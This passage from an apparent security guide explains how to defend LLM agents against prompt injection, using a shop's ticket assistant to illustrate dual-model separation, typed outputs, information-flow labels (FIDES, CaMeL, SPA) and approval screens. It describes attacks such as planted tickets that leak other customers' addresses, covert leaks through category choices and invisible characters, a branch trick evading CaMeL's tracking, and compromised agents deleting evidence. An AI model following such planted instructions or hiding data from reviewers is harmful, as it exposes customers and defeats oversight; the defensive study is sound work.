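Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more general split, the *dual-model* pattern. A *privileged model* receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. It stores each piece of untrusted text under a name, known as a *symbolic variable*, and tells the privileged model only the name. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

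1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The controller reports that the summary is ready, and the privileged model asks it to display `$VAR2`.
5. The controller puts the actual summary on the user's screen.

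An instruction planted in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call a tool. The summary that model writes may still be false or manipulative. Willison describes an attack in which the summary persuades the user to copy a block of encoded text into an outside website. This would leak the data encoded in it, even if the interface blocked every image and link.

The privileged model can move untrusted text around by name but cannot reason about it. It could forward a bug report, for instance, but not work out how to fix the bug. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". He particularly worried about its complexity, because one programming mistake that showed the privileged model untrusted text would undo the protection.

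### Deleting the request after use

The sixth pattern, *context minimisation*, deals with attack text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the request from the context, and the model writes its answer using only the query's results.

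The instruction can still have an effect if part of it ends up in the query. The answer also can't reflect anything else the customer wrote, such as a second question. The shop could use this pattern when an employee pastes a stranger's letter into a request.

### A malicious ticket in the redesigned shop

The shop could combine several of these patterns to answer tickets:

1. An employee opens a ticket and asks for a reply.
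2. The software gives the ticket's text, and nothing else, to a quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model returns one of five categories: "where is my parcel", "return", "refund request", "damaged item" or "other".
4. The software checks that the output exactly matches one of these. It treats anything else as "other".
5. For "other", the employee takes over. For the remaining categories, ordinary code runs a query that the developers wrote in advance, using the customer number of the ticket's owner.
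6. The code inserts the result into a prepared reply and adds the reply to the ticket.

The fortieth ticket contains the instruction to look up other customers and add their details. Even if the quarantined model follows it completely, the model has no lookup tool and no customer data in its context. If it writes a lookup request, the software discards that text and passes the ticket to the employee. If it returns "where is my parcel", the code searches for the ticket owner's orders, finds none because the stranger has no account, and posts a standard reply saying so.

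The customer who claimed a €240 refund in a delivery note also fails. The quarantined model never receives the note, and if the customer repeats the claim in the ticket, the model can at most output the category "refund request". The code for that category sets the refund field to "requested", and no category can set it to "approved".

Developers need to choose the categories with such attacks in mind. A category that closes the ticket would be risky, because a customer reporting fraud may paste the fraudster's email into the complaint, and that email could contain an instruction to choose that category.

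This safety makes the service less personal. Customers get standard replies, and someone who asks two questions may have only one answered. Other requests from employees call for different patterns:

| Employee's request | Suitable pattern | What a planted ticket or record can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Show me order 5521 | Action selector | Mislead the employee who reads it |
| How many of today's tickets are about late parcels? | Map-reduce, with code doing the counting | Make the count wrong by one |
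| Summarise today's tickets | Dual model, with a separate quarantined model for each ticket | Falsify its own summary |
| Which month had the most refunds? | Code then execute | Distort the result if it contains a false refund entry |
| Do whatever customers ask for in today's tickets | None | Choose the assistant's actions |

### Private data inside the quarantine

The quarantined model in the redesigned shop can't leak customer data because it never receives any. The shop might be tempted to show it the customer's record and the staff's notes so that it could write a friendlier reply than any template.

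Dongol proved that separating the models does not prevent a leak when the plan gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it for a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. The email can make the model quote the notes in its reply. The model doesn't have to call a tool, because the plan already includes sending the reply. Having an employee check the draft may not help, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the model can hide stolen data in invisible characters. The model could also write instructions aimed at the next person or agent to read the reply.

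Even a choice between two fixed answers can leak private information. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is secret, but if the model has seen the private notes, a planted email can make its answer depend on what they contain. In the shop, a customer could write a ticket instructing the model to choose "return" if the staff notes mention suspected fraud and "damaged item" if they don't. The standard reply would then reveal whether staff suspect the customer. With five categories, each ticket can reveal up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the customer can open as many tickets as they like.

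The shop should therefore give a quarantined model only data that the author of the untrusted text is already allowed to see. If a reply needs anything else, ordinary code can insert it after the model has finished. Developers may forget this rule as the system grows. That is one reason for systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which attach labels to data and check them automatically.

### Why free text reopens the problem

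Some tasks require the privileged model to know what the untrusted text contains. But showing it the quarantined model's summary would defeat the purpose of the separation, because planted text can make the quarantined model write an instruction into the summary. Willison warned against chaining models like this in 2023.

Short text can also be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could learn about outside software from a strictly formatted description, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this limit is strict enough, since an attacker might invent a function name that reads as a command to delete files.

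Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let only four types of data pass to the privileged model: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. They also limit how many values can pass at once, because a long enough series could spell out a message. They built three agents with and without this protection and attacked each one with a prepared injection:

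| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Tasks completed, unprotected → protected | Attack success, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | Meeting times from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | File and line numbers, and types of bug | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

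The zeros follow from the design, since none of these values can carry an instruction. The change in completed tasks is a better measure of whether the method is practical. The shopping and scheduling agents completed as many tasks as before, because they needed only a few simple facts from the outside text. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer, because a line number and a category can't fully convey the problem a bug report explains. The researchers also needed considerable testing to decide which values to pass on.

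A support ticket asking about a missing parcel fits a category well, but a complaint about a jacket that faded unevenly after one wash loses most of its meaning when reduced to a category.

Restricting a value's type doesn't make the value true. A dishonest review can still receive a relevance score of 10. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one such review among many has little effect. The shop's assistant has no such protection when it classifies a single ticket.

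### How often real tasks fit

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant very rarely needs to let untrusted data choose its actions, so fixing the plan before reading that data would sacrifice little in most cases. This works when the user's request determines the steps. Willison's example of adding the action items from Julia's email to a to-do list qualifies, because the software can extract the items and add them without the privileged model reading them. The request "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them", from *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), does not, because the people who wrote the emails decide what the agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of keeping planning separate from untrusted data.

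To estimate how common such tasks are, Piet and colleagues examined all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Six people judged whether a developer could write a complete program for each task before seeing any page content. For 81% of the tasks, the program would need no model while it ran. The other 19% would need a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to find dissatisfied customers among product reviews. No task required the agent to choose new actions after it started reading. On the site for managing an online store, which is closest to the shop's work, the figures were 82% and 18%.

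These figures are upper limits, because the team did not run an agent and assumed that every website offers a complete and trustworthy set of tools. The real programming interface of the benchmark's forum software supports only 33% of the 129 forum tasks. Benchmark tasks are also self-contained, whereas an employee might ask the assistant to "sort out" a ticket. The shop has an advantage over a general web agent because it controls its own ticket system and can build the tools it lacks.

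*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, a web agent that fixes its plan before executing it. Baya is for tasks whose steps are known in advance, and it can only use websites that have a specially prepared interface.

Zhou and colleagues measured how many tasks agents complete under this kind of separation. They ran CaMeL, which builds on the dual-model pattern, on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. With CaMeL's rules on data movement switched off, so that only the separation remained, the four models they tested completed between 13 and 17 tasks. The researchers' own system, which separates planning from reading less strictly, completed 14 to 18 with its rules off. Strict separation therefore seems to have reduced task completion only slightly, though 21 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Switching on CaMeL's rules reduced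 it much more, to between 4 and 6 tasks.

There is less evidence from commercial products. Archestra, a software vendor, says it turned to the dual-model pattern after trying the existing defences, but a vendor's account of its own product is weak evidence of how well the pattern works for customers.

Developers who want to try plan-then-execute can start from Del Rosario and colleagues' code for three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They argue that the pattern can save money, because the expensive model runs mainly at the planning stage and cheaper models or ordinary code do the rest. Their LangGraph design can also revise the plan partway through, which helps when a step fails. But if the planner reads tool results to do this, text planted in those results can influence the new plan. The shop should switch off replanning for any task that involves tickets, or limit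 the results the planner reads to a fixed list of error codes.

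## Labelling data and enforcing rules on where it may go

A quarantined model can't leak what it never receives, but the shop's developers have to remember to limit what it receives whenever they add a feature. *Information-flow control* enforces such limits automatically, using software that labels every piece of data, updates the labels when the agent combines data, and checks them before each tool call. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents.

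### Two labels and how they combine

A *secrecy label* lists who may read a piece of data. An *integrity label* lists who could have influenced it. Suppose Ana and Ben may read one document, while Ben and Caro may read another. A summary of both could reveal something from either, so only Ben may read it:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Caro} = {Ben}

Integrity labels grow instead of shrinking. If Ana and Ben could have edited the first document, and Ben and Caro the second, any of the three could have influenced the summary:

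{Ana, Ben} ∪ {Ben, Caro} = {Ana, Ben, Caro}

Many systems use only two levels for each kind of label: public or secret, and trusted or untrusted. These labels, like more detailed ones, form a *lattice*, meaning that for any two labels there is a single least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both.

Software can't tell which words in a model's context shaped its reply, so it gives the reply the combined label of everything the model saw. It then checks each tool call against a policy. Costa and colleagues, the Microsoft team that built a system called FIDES, describe two basic rules:

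- **Integrity rule.** The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the call or its arguments.
- **Secrecy rule.** The agent may send data somewhere only if everyone who can read that place may read the data. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of people who can read the destination, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

If a system enforces only the secrecy rule, a planted instruction can still trigger tool calls, but those calls can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. If it enforces only the integrity rule, the agent can disclose a secret, but only when no untrusted text could have prompted the disclosure.

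### The fortieth ticket with labels

Suppose the shop's assistant can search the whole customer database, and the stranger's ticket tells it to add customer 5000's address to its reply. In the worst case the model obeys, and the labels change like this:

| Step | Who could have influenced the context | Who may read what the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a reply | The employee | Anyone |
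| The assistant reads the ticket | The employee and the stranger | Staff and the stranger |
| The assistant reads customer 5000's record | The employee, the stranger, customer 5000 and other staff | Staff |
| The assistant requests the ticket update | No change | Staff, but the stranger can read the ticket |

The software blocks the update under both rules, because the stranger is not allowed to read the data and the stranger's text could have prompted the call. The check does not depend on what the ticket says.

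Suppose customer 4417 asks where their own parcel is. Staff and customer 4417 may read both the ticket and the record, so the secrecy rule permits the reply. A label that only distinguished public from secret would have blocked it, because the record is secret and the ticket is visible outside the shop. The integrity rule still blocks the reply because the customer's words are in the context. If the shop applied that rule to every update, the assistant could never answer a ticket it had read.

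The shop could instead apply the secrecy rule to the reply text and the integrity rule to the refund field. The delivery note could then no longer get the €240 refund approved, but a customer could still talk the assistant into making a false statement on their own ticket. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system built on such field-by-field checks. Untrusted text may appear in a comment but can't fill an approval field. Trusted code can release a checked value from that text, but only for one named field. For example, a file path found in an error log may select the file to edit and nothing else.

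These rules also prevent accidental leaks, where there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read what it writes, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own.

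### Hiding text so that work can continue

Under the integrity rule, an agent that reads one untrusted email can take no consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable, as in Willison's dual-model pattern, so that the planning model sees only the variable's name. Unlike that pattern, FIDES hides a field only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the model might see a ticket's number and date, with a variable in place of the customer's message.

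When the planning model passes a variable to a tool, a policy can require that only trusted data determined the choice of tool and the recipient, while allowing untrusted data in the message body.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text. It can then ask a quarantined model a question and limit the form of the answer. For customer 4417's ticket, the steps might be:

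1. The assistant fetches the ticket, and the software stores the customer's message as `#message`.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether `#message` is a question about a missing parcel. The software accepts only yes or no.
3. It reads the answer, which is yes.
4. It looks up the order, and the software stores the delivery status as `#status`.
5. It updates the ticket with `#status`.

The answer in step 2 is still untrusted, but it carries at most one bit. FIDES adds the type of each value to its label, in order of how much the value can hold:

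yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted free text. The limit applies to each question separately, so a developer also has to limit the number of questions, just as they would limit the number of links an agent may open.

### CaMeL: labels inside a program

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds labels to the code-then-execute pattern, in which the planning model writes a program before it sees any untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the program is written in a restricted form of Python and run by a purpose-built interpreter. The interpreter labels every value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' capabilities against a policy, which is a short Python function.

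For a ticket in the shop, the planning model might write:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(812)
number = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", ticket.text)
order = get_order(number)
update_ticket(812, order.status_and_address)
```

A planted instruction can't add a line to this program, but it can make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. Separating the two models does nothing about that, because the program then sends the wrong customer's address by following its own steps. The capabilities are there for this case. A simplified policy for the update tool would be:

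```python
def may_update(ticket, text):
    return readers(ticket) <= readers(text)
```

In Python, `<=` between sets means "is a subset of". Customer 4417 may read the ticket but not customer 5000's address, so the interpreter refuses the call.

FIDES plans step by step and can react to what it is allowed to see, whereas CaMeL commits to a program. CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a comparison of labels can't, but *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that the security then depends on developers writing a correct policy for each tool. *SoK* (2026) adds that CaMeL assumes the user's request can be trusted, and that several flows may still combine into a harmful one even if each is permitted.

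Neither system prevents a false summary. The labels record only that the summary is untrusted.

### Results on AgentDojo in 2025

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack team, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark combines these with attackers' goals in over 900 ways and places each planted instruction inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded, so no model has to judge the outcome.

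Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly on GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, where nothing then stopped the planning model from opening the variables. With rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent. These counts leave out cases that they judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

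The rules cost the agents many tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent working under the same rules. However, averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of its tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and doubled FIDES's lead over the restricted basic agent to 16%.

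Some of the loss is unavoidable. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. Only 5% of the workspace tasks are like this, which is encouraging for an assistant that works mostly with mail.

In one respect, the experiment was easier for FIDES than a real mailbox would be, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. The shop can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and if it marks more of them as untrusted, its assistant will complete fewer tasks.

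*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment based on a document that the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which was enough to satisfy the benchmark's check for the attacker's text.

### What newer models change

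GPT-4o and o1 are old models, so the losses might have been their fault. Two 2026 studies suggest that the rules themselves account for much of the cost. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models, and Girrens and Wang tested their own system, SPA, on all 97 tasks:

| System and model | Tasks completed, rules off → on | Successful attacks, rules off → on |
|---|---|---|
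| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 67% → 38% | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% → 38% | 4 of 382 → 0 of 357 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | 53% → 29% | 4 of 949 → 0 of 949 |

The banking suite has only 16 tasks, so its completion rates are imprecise. But Garby and colleagues point to a similar drop in Zhou and colleagues' own system, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its rules off and 8 with them on.

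Fixing the plan already stops nearly every attack in this table, but that is weak evidence against having the rules, because the benchmark's attacks are poorly suited to testing them. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack and found that 97 need a tool call or file read that would never appear in the program for the user's task. Fixing the plan generally stops those attacks even without labels. An attacker who knew the shop's design would target the order number in the CaMeL example, where the plan already contains every call the attack needs.

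### Leaks through the choice of action

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning the agent doesn't copy secret data to a place where the wrong people can read it. An attacker may still learn something from the agent's choice of action. For example, the choice between two standard replies could reveal whether staff suspect a customer of fraud.

The stronger guarantee is *noninterference*, under which secret data can't affect anything the attacker observes. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive for FIDES, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent used a tool that might read secret data. They also left out what an attacker could infer from timing.

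Such leaks don't require a planted instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone gives an agent a shared page that mixes true and invented facts about a person and asks it to clean up the page. The agent refused to delete certain entries, which revealed to the attacker that those were true. Against a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion, this attack extracted 34.7% of the private items despite a defence that asks a model to spot privacy violations. The paper's system, FlowSeal, reduced that to zero. It labels records by where they came from and checks every write outside the agent's context. Some checks still need a model to compare the proposed output with the protected records, so the result isn't fully deterministic.

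CaMeL has a strict mode intended to stop leaks through the choice of action, as Dongol notes. If a program takes a branch because of a secret, the interpreter treats whatever happens inside the branch as secret too. Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking, using a trick that the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in 1974. Adapted to the shop, it looks like this:

```python
suspected = True
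clear = True
if notes_mention_fraud:
    clear = False
if clear:
    suspected = False
if suspected:
    update_ticket(812, "We need another day.")
```

If the notes mention fraud, the interpreter sets `clear` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the second branch, so `suspected` stays true and public, and the update goes through. If the notes don't mention fraud, `suspected` becomes false and no update appears. Either way, the public variable matches the secret, because the interpreter can't relabel a variable in a branch it doesn't run.

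A planted email should be unable to make the planning model write such a program, since that model never reads the email. The gap matters more as evidence that CaMeL's tracking guarantees less than it appears to. A second gap is in the code around the interpreter, which starts a new attempt when one fails. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and a program that can retry freely can extract the whole secret.

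Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such gaps. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a secret decides whether the agent adds a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. The researchers proved, with a computer checking the proof, that changing data an observer may not see can't change the results they do see, except by making the program stop or run forever. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem is about probabilities. If μ and ν are the observer's results for two different secrets, and div is the chance that the program never finishes, then

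Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 0.03.

A language this strict would make many tasks impossible, so it includes an *endorse* command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. The proof shows that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets, but it can let false data through, so a reviewer has to examine each use. The team's test agent may write endorsements into its plan before it sees outside data, and it tries each plan on invented data first. Using GPT-5.2 with the rules on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced the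 file, an attack that labels can't distinguish from the user's request.

### Labels that disappear between agents

A label protects data only while software keeps it attached. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. The user asked the first agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. The first agent had a database agent fetch the records, then sent a notification agent a written request containing the summary.

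An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents held the text in variables, so it didn't change their plans. The notification agent received the instruction inside a request from the first agent, which it treated as its user. Its planning model therefore treated the instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and passing the labels along with the data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the new channels. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit the boundary between agents, although the database example shows that a deliberate attack can.

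*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to CaMeL, that a value loses its markers once it enters a model's conversation.

### Labels that survive until Tuesday

Storage can strip labels in the same way. If the assistant writes a summary on Monday and the ticket system saves only the text, nothing in Tuesday's session shows that a stranger's email influenced the summary. To address this, SPA saves the value of every result after each request, along with its labels and a description of what it is and why the agent produced it. When the next request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions. If its plan uses an old result, the software retrieves the value with its original labels.

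SPA also checks the complete plan before any tool runs, including branches that may never execute. Each step in a branch inherits the labels of the condition that leads to it. The plan language doesn't let a branch change a variable that later steps use, so Fenton's trick can't be written in it. If a plan breaks a rule, the software rejects it and doesn't let the model revise it, which avoids the leak through repeated attempts.

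To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With the rules on, the agent reused an earlier result 90% of the time when one was available. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, and SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs recorded as successes. But the attacks were weak, succeeding in only 0.6% of runs even when the researchers switched the rules off and showed the planning model the stored values directly. They acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests instructions designed to take effect later.

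Enforcing the rules again caused a large drop in the share of tasks completed, from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because plans used outside data in actions that required trusted data.

### Who labels ten years of mail

All these systems assume someone has labelled the data correctly. For email, Costa and colleagues infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, though people may have shared the message more widely since. A mail server can check that a message really came from the domain in its sender's address. This supports a label for the sender, but not for everything in the body, which may quote other people.

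The shop's database needs labels for each field and each row. Staff and customer 4417 may read customer 4417's address, but only staff may read the notes about that customer. Customers influence the delivery note, and only staff influence the account notes, unless an employee has pasted in a customer's letter. Old tickets are the hardest to label, because many contain text from customers, staff and the assistant without recording who wrote what. A change history that names the writer of each value would supply integrity labels from the day the shop switches it on. It is safest to treat any older text as untrusted.

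Coarse labels take less work to apply but are more likely to be wrong. GitHub's server for agents can now label its results, marking files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. If an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server will wrongly label it as trusted. Labelling the shop's data this way would mark the whole customer database as trusted, including the delivery notes.

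Microsoft's version of FIDES treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The results of the shop's ticket search are neither trusted nor public, so if they were left unlabelled, neither rule would stop the leak. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

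### When everything ends up restricted

Labels only become more restrictive as a session goes on. In Microsoft's version, once the model has read an untrusted message directly, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the message. An assistant that opens forty tickets in one session can write almost nothing, because it may write only what all forty customers are allowed to read.

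Short sessions, such as a new one for each ticket, help most. Labelling each field separately also helps, because a trusted date stays usable beside an untrusted message. A more experimental method is to look for the few messages that shaped a reply, then regenerate the reply from those alone so that it can have a less restrictive label.

A developer can also let a detector relabel untrusted text as trusted when it finds no attack. This allows many tasks that would otherwise be blocked, but the security guarantee then holds only if the detector doesn't miss an attack. A narrow exception, such as accepting text only if it is one of five ticket categories, is easier to justify because anyone can list the values it allows.

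### How far adoption has got

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line agent also has an experimental version, which users must switch on. Its rules don't yet cover all of GitHub's own tools or any other company's. Microsoft hopes to agree on a common way to send labels through MCP. Until other suppliers adopt one, developers can put a gateway between the agent and a service that doesn't label its data. For each tool, they must describe the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy.

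That is manageable for the shop, which has only a few tools. Microsoft advises against the extra work when an agent has no privileged tools and "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". This exception doesn't apply to the shop's assistant, because a ticket update can publish an address or approve a refund.

How much the shop would gain from labels depends on its other design choices. If software sets the customer number and opens a new session for each ticket, the assistant never holds a second customer's data, and secrecy labels mainly protect the staff notes. If employees need an assistant that searches all 10,000 records and also writes to tickets, labels are one of the few ways to allow both while blocking the release of the address that the stranger asked for.

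## Using human approval, logs and incident response

When a rule stops the assistant from updating a ticket, the software can refuse or ask an employee to decide. Asking makes sense when the action is hard to undo or visible to outsiders, and the employee can tell from the screen whether it is right. In the shop, this covers approving a refund, adding a second customer to a session, and posting a reply that contains anyone's data except the ticket owner's. Searching tickets doesn't need approval. The software can block changes to a ticket's owner without asking anyone, because the assistant should never make them.

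### What the screen must show

Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the file contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on approval screens. The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

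| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence at all. The uncertainty range for the effect of the last step includes zero, so that step may have had no effect. Even with the best screen, about a quarter of the harmful actions got through. Harmful actions were far more common in this test than they would be at work.

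Many real products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use display a raw command on a single line. For the stranger's ticket, which we can number 851, the shop's screen should show at least this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the employee asked for | "Answer ticket 851" |
| The exact text to be posted | The whole reply, including the full address of any link |
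| Who will be able to read it | The person who opened ticket 851, who has no customer account |
| Private data in it | Customer 5000's home address |
| Outside text the assistant had read | Ticket 851, written by a stranger |

The software should fill in these lines from its own records, since a manipulated model could describe the action falsely. It must then post exactly what the employee approved, and ask for approval again if anything changes. The last line can list the texts that might have prompted the action, but it can't identify which one did.

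### What a reviewer cannot see

A reply that reads "We are looking into this" can also contain customer 5000's address in invisible tag characters. The stranger could copy the reply from the website and decode the address, because copying the visible text also copies the hidden characters. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes a security researcher whose username contains part of an instruction hidden in this way.

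The software should therefore remove invisible characters before it displays a draft, and post the cleaned version. It can't remove a message hidden in ordinary words, such as one spelled out by the first letter of each sentence. The only reliable protection against that is to keep other customers' data out of the model's context.

People also miss harm that is visible in principle. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of the participants who saw only a notice at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual, compared with 25% of those interrupted by an alert at the suspicious output. In the email task, where the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence, the alert raised the reporting rate only from 9.3% to 15%. In a web search task, where participants could check the output easily,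 it raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these differences are rough. They still suggest that a warning helps little unless the employee has a quick way to check it.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study of approval prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a specially prepared coding environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

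The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed, so 110 commands would have passed both. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

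Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also risked little, since the code wasn't theirs. People who expect attacks do better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, though some did so by blocking nearly every command.

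Neither the 13.6% nor the 89% applies directly to a support desk. A developer can recognise a command that deletes a whole disk, but another customer's address in a reply looks like any other address, and a wrongly approved refund looks like a correct one. Both the employee and the classifier could therefore do worse at a support desk. Employees might also do better, because they are responsible for real customers and may see fewer prompts than a programmer. The decline in attention over a session is the finding most likely to apply to a support desk as well.

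### Three ways to decide when to ask

| Method | What happens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | The employee confirms each consequential action | The employee stops reading, or turns the prompts off |
| Approve only rule-breaking flows | Software allows actions that satisfy its data rules and asks about the rest | Labels may be wrong, and the employee may still approve an attack |
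| Automatic review | A classifier judges each action | The classifier misses some attacks, and an attacker can look for those |

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and the company reported 97% in August. Most of these commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may pay more attention when approving a plan, although the plan may not show what data each step will use.

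Some people stop using approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of how agents handled files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval prompts, because software can show that many actions comply with the rules and ask a person only about those that break one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals an agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the average total was 48.2 when a person approved every consequential action, 32.4 when the software asked only about rule violations, and 18.8 when FIDES also hid untrusted text from the planning model.

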